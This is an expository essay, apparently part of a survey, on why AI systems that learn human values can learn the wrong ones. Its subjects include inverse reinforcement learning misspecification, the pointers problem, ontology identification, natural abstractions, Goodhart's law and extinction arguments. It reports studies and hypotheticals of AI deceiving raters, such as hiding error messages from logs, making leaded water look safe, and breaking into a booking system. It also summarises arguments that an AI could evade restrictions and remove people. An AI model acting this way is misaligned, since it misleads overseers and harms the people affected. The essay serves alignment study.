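Suppose a resident picks filter A over filter B 73 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that A is worth 1 point more to her, and one that assumes β = 2 infers half a point, but both rank A above B. A learner using the Boltzmann model can therefore rank the options correctly even if a person often slips, as long as her most frequent choice is the best one. It would rank Alice's options wrongly, because she makes the worse choice on eight days out of nine.

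All three models fail if the learner has the person's discount factor wrong. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole history, these additions cancel out except for a constant that depends on the starting state. They change no choice, so a learner that assumes γ cannot tell the new reward function from the old one. If the person's discount factor is really γ′, something is left over:

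$$\sum_t \gamma'^{\,t}\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma-\gamma')\sum_t \gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The remainder shrinks as γ approaches γ′, but it grows with the size of Φ, which has no limit. Suppose the town's AI assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the residents' true factor is 0.99. If Φ is −1,000 for a day of brown water and 0 for any other day, the altered reward function explains the residents' behaviour exactly as well as the original. But when the AI plans with the true factor, it gives every day of brown water a bonus of 10 points.

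In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to do only slight harm. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that this is not guaranteed. It measures error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Any difference between the assumed and the true discount factor, however small, allows an error of about 0.5, which the paper describes as very large. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an exact match is unlikely.

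The same holds for a wrong model of how the world responds to actions. If the AI believes that flushing the main never bursts a pipe, it can explain residents' requests for flushing equally well whatever reward it assigns to a burst, so that reward could be anything. A wrong prediction can thus lead the AI to learn the wrong values. The paper also cites Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases.

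Small errors in the record of behaviour can matter too. A resident who picks filter A 50.1 per cent of the time and one who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, and a slight error in the record could make one look like the other. The paper proves that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and entropy models, can rule out near-total reversals of this kind. The scale exaggerates the harm in this example, since neither resident cares much which filter she gets.

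These theorems concern worst cases. They show that a nearly correct behavioural model does not guarantee nearly correct learned values, but they do not establish how large the error usually is. The 2024 paper suggests that considering fewer reward functions might exclude the worst pairs, provided the true reward function is still included.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a model of how the rater behaves. The standard method assumes that she sees everything that happened, which is rarely true. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* begins with an extreme example. An AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, and he doesn't notice it in the pictures. When a picture of a news broadcast shows mass graves,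 he ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

Better reasoning by the evaluator would not fully solve this. Wentworth points out that people care about the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect, and that those choices can't reveal how much they care.

The danger is greater if the AI searches for worlds that will pass inspection. Alignment researchers call a possible future a siren world if it looks irresistible to its inspectors but hides something terrible. The thought experiment starts with a malicious AI that designs such a future, but if siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures for the one that looks best may find one without any malicious designer. The search may also find a marketing world, which hides no atrocity but sacrifices everything else to make a good impression. A truly happy world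 may look worse than a marketing world, because its people would not spend their days displaying their happiness to possible observers.

Extra checks do not remove the problem, because the search then favours futures that pass those checks as well. A smaller search is safer. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, and a siren world is unlikely to be among so few unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that tries to pass the inspection. This assumes that siren worlds are rare, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

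Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what an AI learns from raters who see only part of the result. Let V(w) be the true value of a history w, and o(w) the part of it that the rater sees. From this she forms a belief B(w′ | o(w)) about which history w′ actually occurred, and she rates the history by its expected value under that belief. The standard method then learns, up to a constant,

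$$U(w) = \sum_{w'} B(w' \mid o(w))\, V(w')$$

Training on U produces policies whose results look good to the rater. Suppose the town's residents judge their water only by its appearance and any reports they receive, and the AI can choose among three treatments:

| Treatment | True value | What residents believe | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the lead, leaving harmless cloudiness | 9 | Half likely to be safe | 4.5 |
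| Remove the lead and pay for daily laboratory reports | 8 | Certainly safe | 8 |
| Leave the lead in and make the water perfectly clear | 0 | 95 per cent likely to be safe (and then worth 10) | 9.5 |

The AI chooses the clear water with lead in it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy scores higher by making people overestimate its results. Their definition doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive anyone. If the third treatment is unavailable, the AI chooses the laboratory reports, which subtract 1 point and serve only to reassure people. This is overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value so that people will not underestimate its work.

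They proved that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best, as long as each history always produces the same observations. A policy's average U minus its average V equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the truly best policy, because the policy that looks best has a higher average U and a lower average V. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

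In one set of simulations, an AI installs software and a simulated rater reads the log. In the first task, the AI can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the rater is not suspicious enough of a log with no messages. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, and a rater who is too suspicious of silence teaches the AI to fill the log with unnecessary detail. The level of suspicion at which the AI's behaviour changed matched the theory exactly in the first task and with four exceptions in the second.

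The obvious fix is to tell the learner what the rater sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this fix in four cases where the standard method had learned a wrong policy. It produced the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the AI kept hiding errors, because even a perfect model of the rater can leave her values ambiguous.

The residents' rating of clear water, for example, gives only a weighted average, 0.95 times the value of safe water plus 0.05 times the value of water with lead. The true values of 10 and 0 produce a rating of 9.5, but so do values of 9 and 19. An AI that knew exactly how the residents reason could therefore still conclude that they like lead. Ratings that distinguish the two kinds of water would remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues proved that when feedback leaves no ambiguity, a sufficiently small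 error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values. This result is much more encouraging than those for discount factors and dynamics.

As evidence beyond toy examples, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged from training with raters who had limited time or saw only part of the result. Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described another study in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. It used tasks whose true reward was known, and training on human feedback improved the evaluators' ratings while actual performance got worse. Dragan also gave a hypothetical example in which a user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's.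 The user sees only the reservation and gives the AI a thumbs up.

### Better models of people

Researchers can add known biases to the behavioural model, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice. An AI can even learn more from a bias it understands than from rational behaviour. If Alice were rational and did the task on the first day, an observer would learn only that R is above 1. If the observer instead knows that she is a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, and she puts the task off until the last day, the observer can infer that R is between 2 and 3. She would have worked earlier if R were above 3, and she would not have worked on the last day if R were below 2.

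Random errors can help in the same way. A resident who always picks the best of three filters shows nothing about how she ranks the other two. If she instead follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and picks the filters 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, her choices show that each filter is worth about 1 point more than the next. This is why, in Skalse and Abate's results, an AI can learn the whole ranking of policies with a correct Boltzmann model but not with a correct optimality model.

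These gains depend on knowing the bias accurately. An observer who thought Alice's k was 0.5 would infer from the same nine days that R lies between 1.5 and 2, which excludes the true value of 2.4. Psychologists have also documented far more biases than anyone has built into a behavioural model.

An AI could try to learn people's biases from data, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, it can't learn both biases and preferences from behaviour alone. They mention a later method that adds assumptions, including that people are close to noisily rational. Another way is to study choices where people's preferences are already known. An experimenter could pay the town's residents to pick the safest of several labelled bottles, and learn from their mistakes how they misread labels. The AI would then have to assume that they misread labels the same way at home.

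Language models may already contain much of the missing knowledge, because people often write about what they want and about each other's mistakes. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. By 2024, she expected Google's Gemini to know that the owner probably cared about it. She worried instead that developers train models on human feedback and have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the model's goal. She thought asking the model directly was promising, but its answers could depend on the wording. When asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness were very difficult to achieve, a model answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it did not. She also recommended that an AI stay uncertain about what people want, which helps when the feedback doesn't settle the question, but warned that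 it will still draw the wrong conclusions from systematically biased feedback.

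## Values stated in concepts that the world may not contain

An AI could have a perfect model of people's mistakes, learn their values from their choices without error, and still not know which outcomes would satisfy those values. People care about things in their own picture of the world, such as clean water, happy neighbours and old friendships. If that picture is wrong, or just very different from the AI's, the AI has to work out what the values refer to. If it gets this wrong, it makes the concept error in the definition of the gap.

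### The pointers problem

Wentworth's argument in *The Pointers Problem* rests on four premises:

1. People value how things are, and not only how things look to them. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave a name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the engraver skips the job, the customer may never find out, but still did not get what he wanted.
2. Most of what people value is latent. Nobody observes happiness directly, and a smiling face may be a forced grin.
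3. The latent variables belong to a human model of the world. People had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they don't care about individual molecules. They care about people, trees and cars, the large-scale things in terms of which they describe the world.
4. That model may be wrong about which large-scale things exist.

If all four are true, it can be unclear what it would mean to satisfy someone's values. Those values take their inputs from the person's model of the world, but she wants them satisfied in the world itself, which may contain nothing that corresponds to those inputs. Wentworth calls this a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to each latent variable in a person's model, and to define "corresponds" precisely enough for an AI to use.

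The argument also affects the definition of the gap, in which V gave every actual history w a true value. If Wentworth is right, people have only a function v, which values histories as their own model describes them. V then depends on a translation ψ from the world into that model:

$$V(w) = v(\psi(w))$$

If ψ has no clear answer for a history, then V has none either, so a plan that leads to that history has no definite actual value to compare with the AI's score.

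Wentworth's test case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose she leaves food out for her grandmother's ghost, and the AI correctly believes that there are no ghosts. The AI could fake signs of a contented ghost, but she wants the ghost to be happy, not just to believe that it is. It could judge its actions by the total happiness of actual ghosts, but that total is zero whatever it does. It could also try to work out what she would want if she learned the truth, but her wish for a happy ghost doesn't determine the answer. She might stop leaving food, continue in her grandmother's memory, or decide that what mattered all along was the family's gratitude.

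Clean water is an easier case. Suppose a town's residents have no notion of a colourless pollutant, and lead gets into the supply. Their word "clean" could now mean either water that looks and smells right or water that does no harm. The two have coincided in almost every case the residents know of. But if they once closed a clear well because people who drank from it fell ill, that is good evidence they valued clear water for being safe. "Actually clean" then has a fairly definite meaning, although the residents could not have explained it in terms of lead.

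Other cases are less clear. Water from limestone contains dissolved calcium, which makes it impure but harmless. Another supply might contain so little lead that it would harm one resident in a million. Chemists can work out the size of the risk, but chemistry doesn't determine whether water with that risk counts as clean, and the residents may never have had a view on that.

### Whose model should the AI use?

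An AI that wants to help these residents can plan with their model, where their values apply directly, but it will then predict that clear water is safe. It will make better predictions if it plans with its own chemical model, but that model contains the concentrations of hundreds of substances and no variable called "clean".

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of their outcomes does not avoid the dilemma, because people would predict the outcomes with their own model of the world. Some actions may not fit into that model. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker could not have described.

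Wentworth considers this worse than the problem Steinhardt described, in which a person's values are latent variables in the AI's model and errors in that model distort them. Engineers can try to improve the AI's model, but the inputs to the values are latent variables in the human's model, which engineers cannot choose. Even an AI with a perfect model of the world would have to translate values out of the human's flawed model.

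In a published review of the essay, the reviewer objects that people do not have a fixed model, because they learn. A person who hears about lead for the first time still values clean water. The reviewer therefore treats the person's model as a starting point that many different, more detailed hypotheses could refine. Each hypothesis has an interpretation map ι, which assigns every detailed state s to a state of the original model, consistently with what that model allows to happen. If r is the reward in the original model, the reward for the detailed state is r(ι(s)). The person can then learn which hypothesis is true without her values losing their meaning.

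This removes the paradox of valuing things defined in a wrong model, but the original model can never change. If that model contains only clear and brown water, every hypothesis has to assign water with lead to one of the two. The reviewer also notes that the AI should start from the user's beliefs so that she has reason to trust its plans, but that it is then unclear how it could do better than she does. The reviewer answers that the AI has other sources of information, including a computer on which it can run its own calculations.

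### The diamond maximiser

The values in these examples are vague. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a reference site on alignment, examines whether a precise goal would avoid the problem. It imagines an AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, which can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The AI also has unlimited computing power, which sets many other difficulties aside.

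The programmers first have to find the part of the AI's model that represents diamonds. If the AI may use any program that predicts its camera images, the best program might describe every atom, but the programmers have no general method for finding that description inside the program. They know how to read only the predicted images, and an AI rewarded for images of diamonds could fake the images, as with the delusion box.

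Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclear physics. They restrict the AI to hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. In its model, each atom has a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the atoms numbered 6 whose list contains exactly four other atoms numbered 6. In a world of indivisible atoms, this AI would make diamonds.

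In the actual world, the AI's experiments produce results that depend on what is inside atoms, but the AI cannot consider the hypothesis that atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls what the AI's camera shows. The AI therefore tries to maximise diamond in the world outside this computer. Arbital does not predict what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds. Mythos 5 also took the actual world for a simulation, but it could have considered the possibility that the world was real.

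Letting the AI consider nuclear physics would not help if its utility function still counted only indivisible carbon. Suppose it becomes 99.9 per cent sure that atoms have parts. A plan that would produce a million tonnes of diamond if atoms do have parts scores zero, because none of that diamond contains indivisible carbon. A plan expected to produce one gram of diamond in the world outside the imaginary computer scores 0.001 grams, so the AI prefers it. Arbital notes that an AI that gives nuclear worlds a probability of zero behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to what happens in them. As with the wrong models and wrong rewards discussed earlier, we could not tell from behaviour alone whether the AI's beliefs or its values were at fault.

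A person in the AI's position would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and states that no general formula for it was known. The step can also involve a value judgement. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons and slowly decays into nitrogen. The old utility function does not determine whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

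Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who values people and learns that minds have parts has to decide how much to care about a mind with only some of those parts. Neuroscience can establish that chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, but not how much those differences matter.

The AI could ask its programmers about such cases, but only if it could still identify the programmers. If it identifies them as objects built of indivisible carbon and other atoms, they disappear from its model along with the diamonds. The same problem can arise without new physics. An AI with limited computing power would describe an aeroplane by its wings for some purposes and by its atoms for others. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a utility function written for the old format might no longer count any.

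Much as in Hibbard's proposal, the AI could search each new model for a structure that fits a description, or for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures. Either search might find several matches. Arbital recommends asking people which one they meant, instead of having the AI average over the matches as if it were unsure of a fact.

A critic commenting on the article thinks the whole difficulty arises only because the goal is written in terms of a fixed physics. An AI that had learned from evidence what "programmer" means could use the same evidence again after its model of physics changed. This reply is strong for a value-learning AI, because its goals do come from evidence. An AI that had learned about diamonds from labelled examples could still recognise those examples after discovering protons, so it would not need to imagine a giant computer. But the examples would not settle whether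 carbon-14 counts if the people who labelled them had not distinguished the two kinds of carbon.

### Matching an old model to a new one

De Blanc proposed the rebinding procedure that produced the translation from a four-position corridor to a five-position one. It requires both models to have a finite number of states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

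The procedure looks for two translations. The map φ gives the probability that a new state counts as each old state, and a second map, here called B, translates back from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and the observations should also match:

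$$B\,T_0^x\,\varphi \approx T_1^x \qquad \varphi\,T_1^x\,B \approx T_0^x \qquad A_0\,\varphi \approx A_1 \qquad A_1\,B \approx A_0$$

De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and added up the results. A program then started from random maps and adjusted them step by step to reduce the total. It reached several solutions, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

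In the corridor, the agent can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Number the old positions 1 to 4 and the new ones 1 to 5. The best map matched them as follows:

| New position | Counts as old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

In the other direction, old position 3 became new position 4 with probability 0.715 and new position 3 with probability 0.283.

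Suppose the agent is at new position 4 and steps right. New position 4 counts as old position 3, and a step right from there leads to old position 4, which correctly translates back to new position 5. The translation works badly from new position 3, which counts as old position 2 or 3 with about equal probability. A step right then leads to old position 3 or 4, which translates back to new position 5 with a probability of about 50 per cent, new position 4 with 36 per cent and new position 3 with 14 per cent. The correct result is new position 4 with certainty. Some mismatch is unavoidable because crossing the corridor takes three steps in the old model and four in the new one, but the size of the mismatch at each state shows where the old concepts fit badly.

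To carry the utility function over, the agent averages the old utilities:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s_0} \varphi(s_0 \mid s)\, U_0(s_0)$$

The doubtful middle position does not matter to an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end. But suppose the agent wants to be in the right half of the corridor, which in the old model meant position 3 or 4. In the new model, positions 4 and 5 then score 1, and the middle scores 0.496. Even if the agent knows for certain that it is in the middle, it is still unclear whether the middle belongs to the right half. The formula treats this question about meaning as if it were uncertainty about a fact, and averages the possible answers with nearly even odds. Arbital advises against this kind of averaging.

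The procedure can also give a confident but wrong answer. Suppose the old model of the town's water has two states, clean and brown, and the only observation is whether the water looks clear. The new model adds a third state, clear water that contains lead. This water looks like clean water and responds to flushing in the same way, so the best map counts it as clean and gives it the full utility of clean water. If the old model had included the illnesses that bad water causes, there would have been some evidence to distinguish the two. The procedure preserves what the old concepts helped predict, which may differ from why people cared about them.

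De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions and that both models divide time into steps of the same length. He hoped that others would study how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that simplicity cannot separate preferences from mistakes, describes his attempt at a more general approach in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP. Model splintering occurs when the concepts used to define a goal break down, and concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts into the new model of the world. Armstrong puts all such cases on a scale that runs from a car painted an unfamiliar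 colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the basic description of the world.

A concept can have one successor, several or none. Inertial mass, a concept from Newton's physics, has essentially one successor in relativity. Temperature has at least two. Physicists define it by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, while people who say it feels hot today are talking about how their bodies and brains register heat. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but an AI told to keep a house at a comfortable temperature would have to know which meaning applies. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successors in modern physics, though Armstrong's host, Daniel Filan, points out that people still use the words without trouble.

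Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a test in which an AI learns from pictures of people. Pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, and the others have the word "sad". The AI earns reward for the happy ones. The test then shows the AI pictures in which the face and the word disagree, so its training no longer determines which it should aim for. The AI should notice this and produce both possible goals, smiling faces and the written word.

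The number of candidates depends on what else the AI has seen. In a simpler task, each picture shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any stroke of either digit would also be enough to sort the pictures. If the AI then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. If it instead sees digits whose left and right halves do not match, it learns to separate the left half from the right. In the town, an AI could learn that "clean" has two possible meanings from unlabelled samples in which the lead varies while the water stays clear, but only if somebody had measured the lead.

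Armstrong regards producing the right candidate as most of the work. Once an AI is considering both videos of happy people and actual happy people as possible goals, somebody can tell it which to choose, or it can look for outcomes that do well on both, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose clear water with lead scores 10 for appearance and 1 for safety, while slightly cloudy water without lead scores 5 for each. The water with lead wins by 11 to 10 if the scores are added, but the cloudy water wins by 3.2 to 2.3 if their natural logarithms are added, because a very low score on either candidate then counts heavily. Armstrong offers this method as a placeholder and sees asking a human as a stopgap for present systems.

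Combining the candidates fails if they are opposites. In Filan's example, the evidence so far fits wanting a high bank balance, but it fits equally well with wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing record, reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. An AI that weighted the two equally would have no reason to raise or lower the balance once the blockchain reached that length. Armstrong replies that nothing else in human preferences behaves like this, and that people would reject the reversal if asked. He accepts that this reply relies on assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values, as his earlier result with Mindermann implies it must. Those assumptions are very plausible here, but they would help less in choosing between candidates that people could reasonably endorse.

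The people who declared that all men are created equal did not have votes for women in mind, but Armstrong sees a fairly direct path from one to the other, which is some reason for optimism. He also thinks that human rights have been easy to extend partly because there is a clear division between humans and everything else. The fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the division is less clear, and there would be more disputes if Neanderthals had survived. A powerful AI could make unclear cases common, for example by creating new kinds of minds. Armstrong suggests that it might be better not to create some of these minds.

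He has a mathematical framework for comparing the predictions of an old and a new set of features, but he is unsure whether it is useful, because it is general enough to cover both successes and failures. He thinks whether human values can be extended safely is mainly a question for experiments.

### Do different minds find the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if the AI already had the concepts in which people state their values. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that it often will. *Natural Abstraction* divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a small summary of a system's details is usually all that matters to things far away from it, and that people's everyday concepts are such summaries. The second is that many different kinds of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. Topos Institute's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which describes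 Wentworth's view, adds that science could not work as it does unless such summaries were common.

*The Pointers Problem* argues, for example, that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees recur in many places, and that examining one tree gives information about others. Language and AI provide further evidence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have mostly worked out what the words could refer to. Researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

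Wentworth and Lorell proved that translation is guaranteed under a certain condition. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each latent variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent variable is called natural if either observation alone is also enough to determine it. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is always a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, so knowing Bob's is enough to work out Alice's.

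Given the value of Bob's latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Each still determines Alice's variable, so the value computed from X₁ must always equal the value computed from X₂. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has a single value for each value of Bob's.

The converse is also true. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for the connection between them. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, she needs a variable that each observation determines on its own, which means a natural one.

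Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. One can work out the temperature from any sizeable part of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give almost no information about those of a distant part. Temperature is therefore approximately natural, and the theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result she noted for the first, compared with one bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias can work out Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

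A natural latent variable does not always exist, and the theorem is about prediction, not value. It gives the residents little help with the lead. Two glasses from the same main contain about the same concentration of lead, so the concentration is approximately natural for anyone who measures it. But the residents only look at the water, and lead does not change how it looks. They agree with the AI about how the glasses will look, and the theorem can guarantee at most that the AI can express their notion of clear water.

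The theorem can even supply a translation that nobody would accept. Suppose a family hears noises in the attic and the cellar and attributes them to a ghost's mood. The noises in either room alone reveal the mood, and given the mood, the noises in the two rooms are independent. The AI predicts the same noises but attributes them to the wind. If the theorem's conditions hold, the ghost's mood is a function of the wind. An AI asked to keep the ghost happy might then shelter the house from the wind. That would stop the noises without giving the family what they wanted, because the translation preserves everything they could predict from the ghost's mood but not the reason they cared about it.

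The hypothesis is most convincing for values that depend on well-defined physical things. An AI that understands chemistry will probably have a concept of lead, whatever else it has learned. Current language models may also learn human concepts that an alien would lack, because they are trained on what people write. But different internal concepts can predict the same human judgements and still give different answers in cases that no human has judged.

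According to the research overview *Natural abstractions*, researchers hope to find the part of an AI that acts like a utility function and replace it with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has. This would work only for values that those concepts can express.

So far, the research has used mostly simple examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, observes that Wentworth and Lorell usually discuss gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts for testing the mathematics, starting with balls, oranges, an enclosed gas and a particular dog called Fido, and ending with monogamy and consciousness. The post reports no results, and its author expects the list to be too short.

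The comments below it give reasons to expect trouble with value-laden concepts. One reader proposes adding honesty to the list. People put out traps that lead ants to carry poison home as food, and hardly anyone calls this dishonest, perhaps because people don't see ants as partners in communication. The reader worries that a much more capable AI might see people the same way. Another points out that an ambush in war is deceptive but not clearly dishonest, while waving a white flag to lure the enemy into a trap is dishonest, because both sides benefit from being able to surrender. A third argues that the word "dishonest" already implies that the behaviour is bad.

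Even some concepts of ordinary objects may depend on human purposes. Chairs vary so much in shape that they may have in common only that one person can sit on them, which would matter little to a mind without a body. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis more generally, arguing that abstractions depend on the observer. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* cites some evidence for this from studies in which people tended to sort objects by shape, while dogs relied more on size and texture.

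An AI could still learn a concept that depends on human purposes by also learning those purposes. It could predict what people would sit on, and learn from many examples which deceptions they condemn. But if "dishonest" partly means "deceptive in a way that people condemn", the AI couldn't apply the word to a new kind of case just from an accurate description of what happened. It would also need to know whether people would condemn the deception, which is part of what it was using the concept to find out.

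## Why strong optimisation can widen the gap

An AI that carries out only its highest-scoring plan can misjudge thousands of others without harming anyone. But a plan can score highly because it is good or because the AI overrates it, so choosing the highest score tends to favour plans that the AI greatly overrates.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the town's AI compares several plans that are equally good. It misjudges each one by a random amount, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so it underrates plans as often as it overrates them. The winner is the plan with the largest error in its favour:

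| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The AI's scores are right on average, but its score for the plan it chooses is too high. Errors that several plans share do less harm, because they shift those plans' scores together. If the errors for any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, every figure in the table halves.

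A wider search can still be worthwhile, because it can get the town better water even though it widens the gap. Suppose the plans' actual values vary as much as the errors do. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores 4.6 points above the average plan, 2.3 from error and 2.3 from real advantage. With 100 plans, the error and the real advantage are 1.8 points each.

This result depends on large errors being extremely rare. A standard normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million cases. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, so that one error in 25 exceeds 5. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a heavy tail, and it changes the outcome of the search:

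| Plans compared | Type of error | Average overestimate of the winner | Winner's actual advantage over the average plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Normal | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | Normal | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Heavy-tailed | about 18 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | Heavy-tailed | about 56 | about 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring plan is nearly always the one that the AI overrates most, and it is hardly better than a plan picked at random. Choosing from 1,000 plans instead of 100 makes the choice worse. The opposite holds if the actual values have a heavier tail than the errors, because a plan with a very high score is then usually very good. Cross and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso on heavy-tailed errors in training on human feedback. Kwa and colleagues found conditions under which training fails in this way despite the usual penalty for moving far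 from the original model.

### Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded it for total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel.

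In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law:

- Regressional: choosing plans by their scores also selects for errors, as in the optimiser's curse.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not under extreme ones. More chlorine makes the town's water safer up to a point, and beyond that it makes people ill.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Houses on the newer main may have both cleaner water and newer taps, but new taps would not clean the water elsewhere.
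- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy. In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi paid for every dead rat, an example from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. A payment like that gives people a reason to breed rats.

Most fears of catastrophe are based on extremal Goodhart. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the reasoning in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate well with the true one across a limited range of options. A much stronger search covers far more options, and the correlation may break down among them. If it does, a maximal score is no evidence of true value, so one should expect the highest-scoring option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to people.

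### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but they set out a typical argument for it:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to ground in physics.
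2. An AI with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object to milder disruption, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
4. Restrictions will not hold back a powerful enough AI. It could act through people and institutions, build copies of itself, take the restrictions apart, or do something nobody foresaw.

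The difficulties with behavioural models and ontologies make the first premise very plausible. The second is more doubtful, because the AI might be able to fully achieve an imperfect goal with few resources, or the goal might still give great weight to what people need. The argument also applies only in the limit of extreme optimisation. It does not show how much optimisation would be dangerous, or whether anyone will build an AI capable of it.

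Kovarik and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is unsafe to test by experiment and hard to test mathematically. In a suitable model, "human" and "harm" could not be basic terms, the AI could take apart almost anything, and extinction would be possible. The AI would also need a realistic way around its restrictions. Yet the model would have to be simple enough for experts to find strategies and prove them near-optimal. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current methods may be unable to meet all these requirements at once. The theorems researchers have proved come from much simpler models and mostly address one step in the argument, from an imperfect goal to a terrible result.

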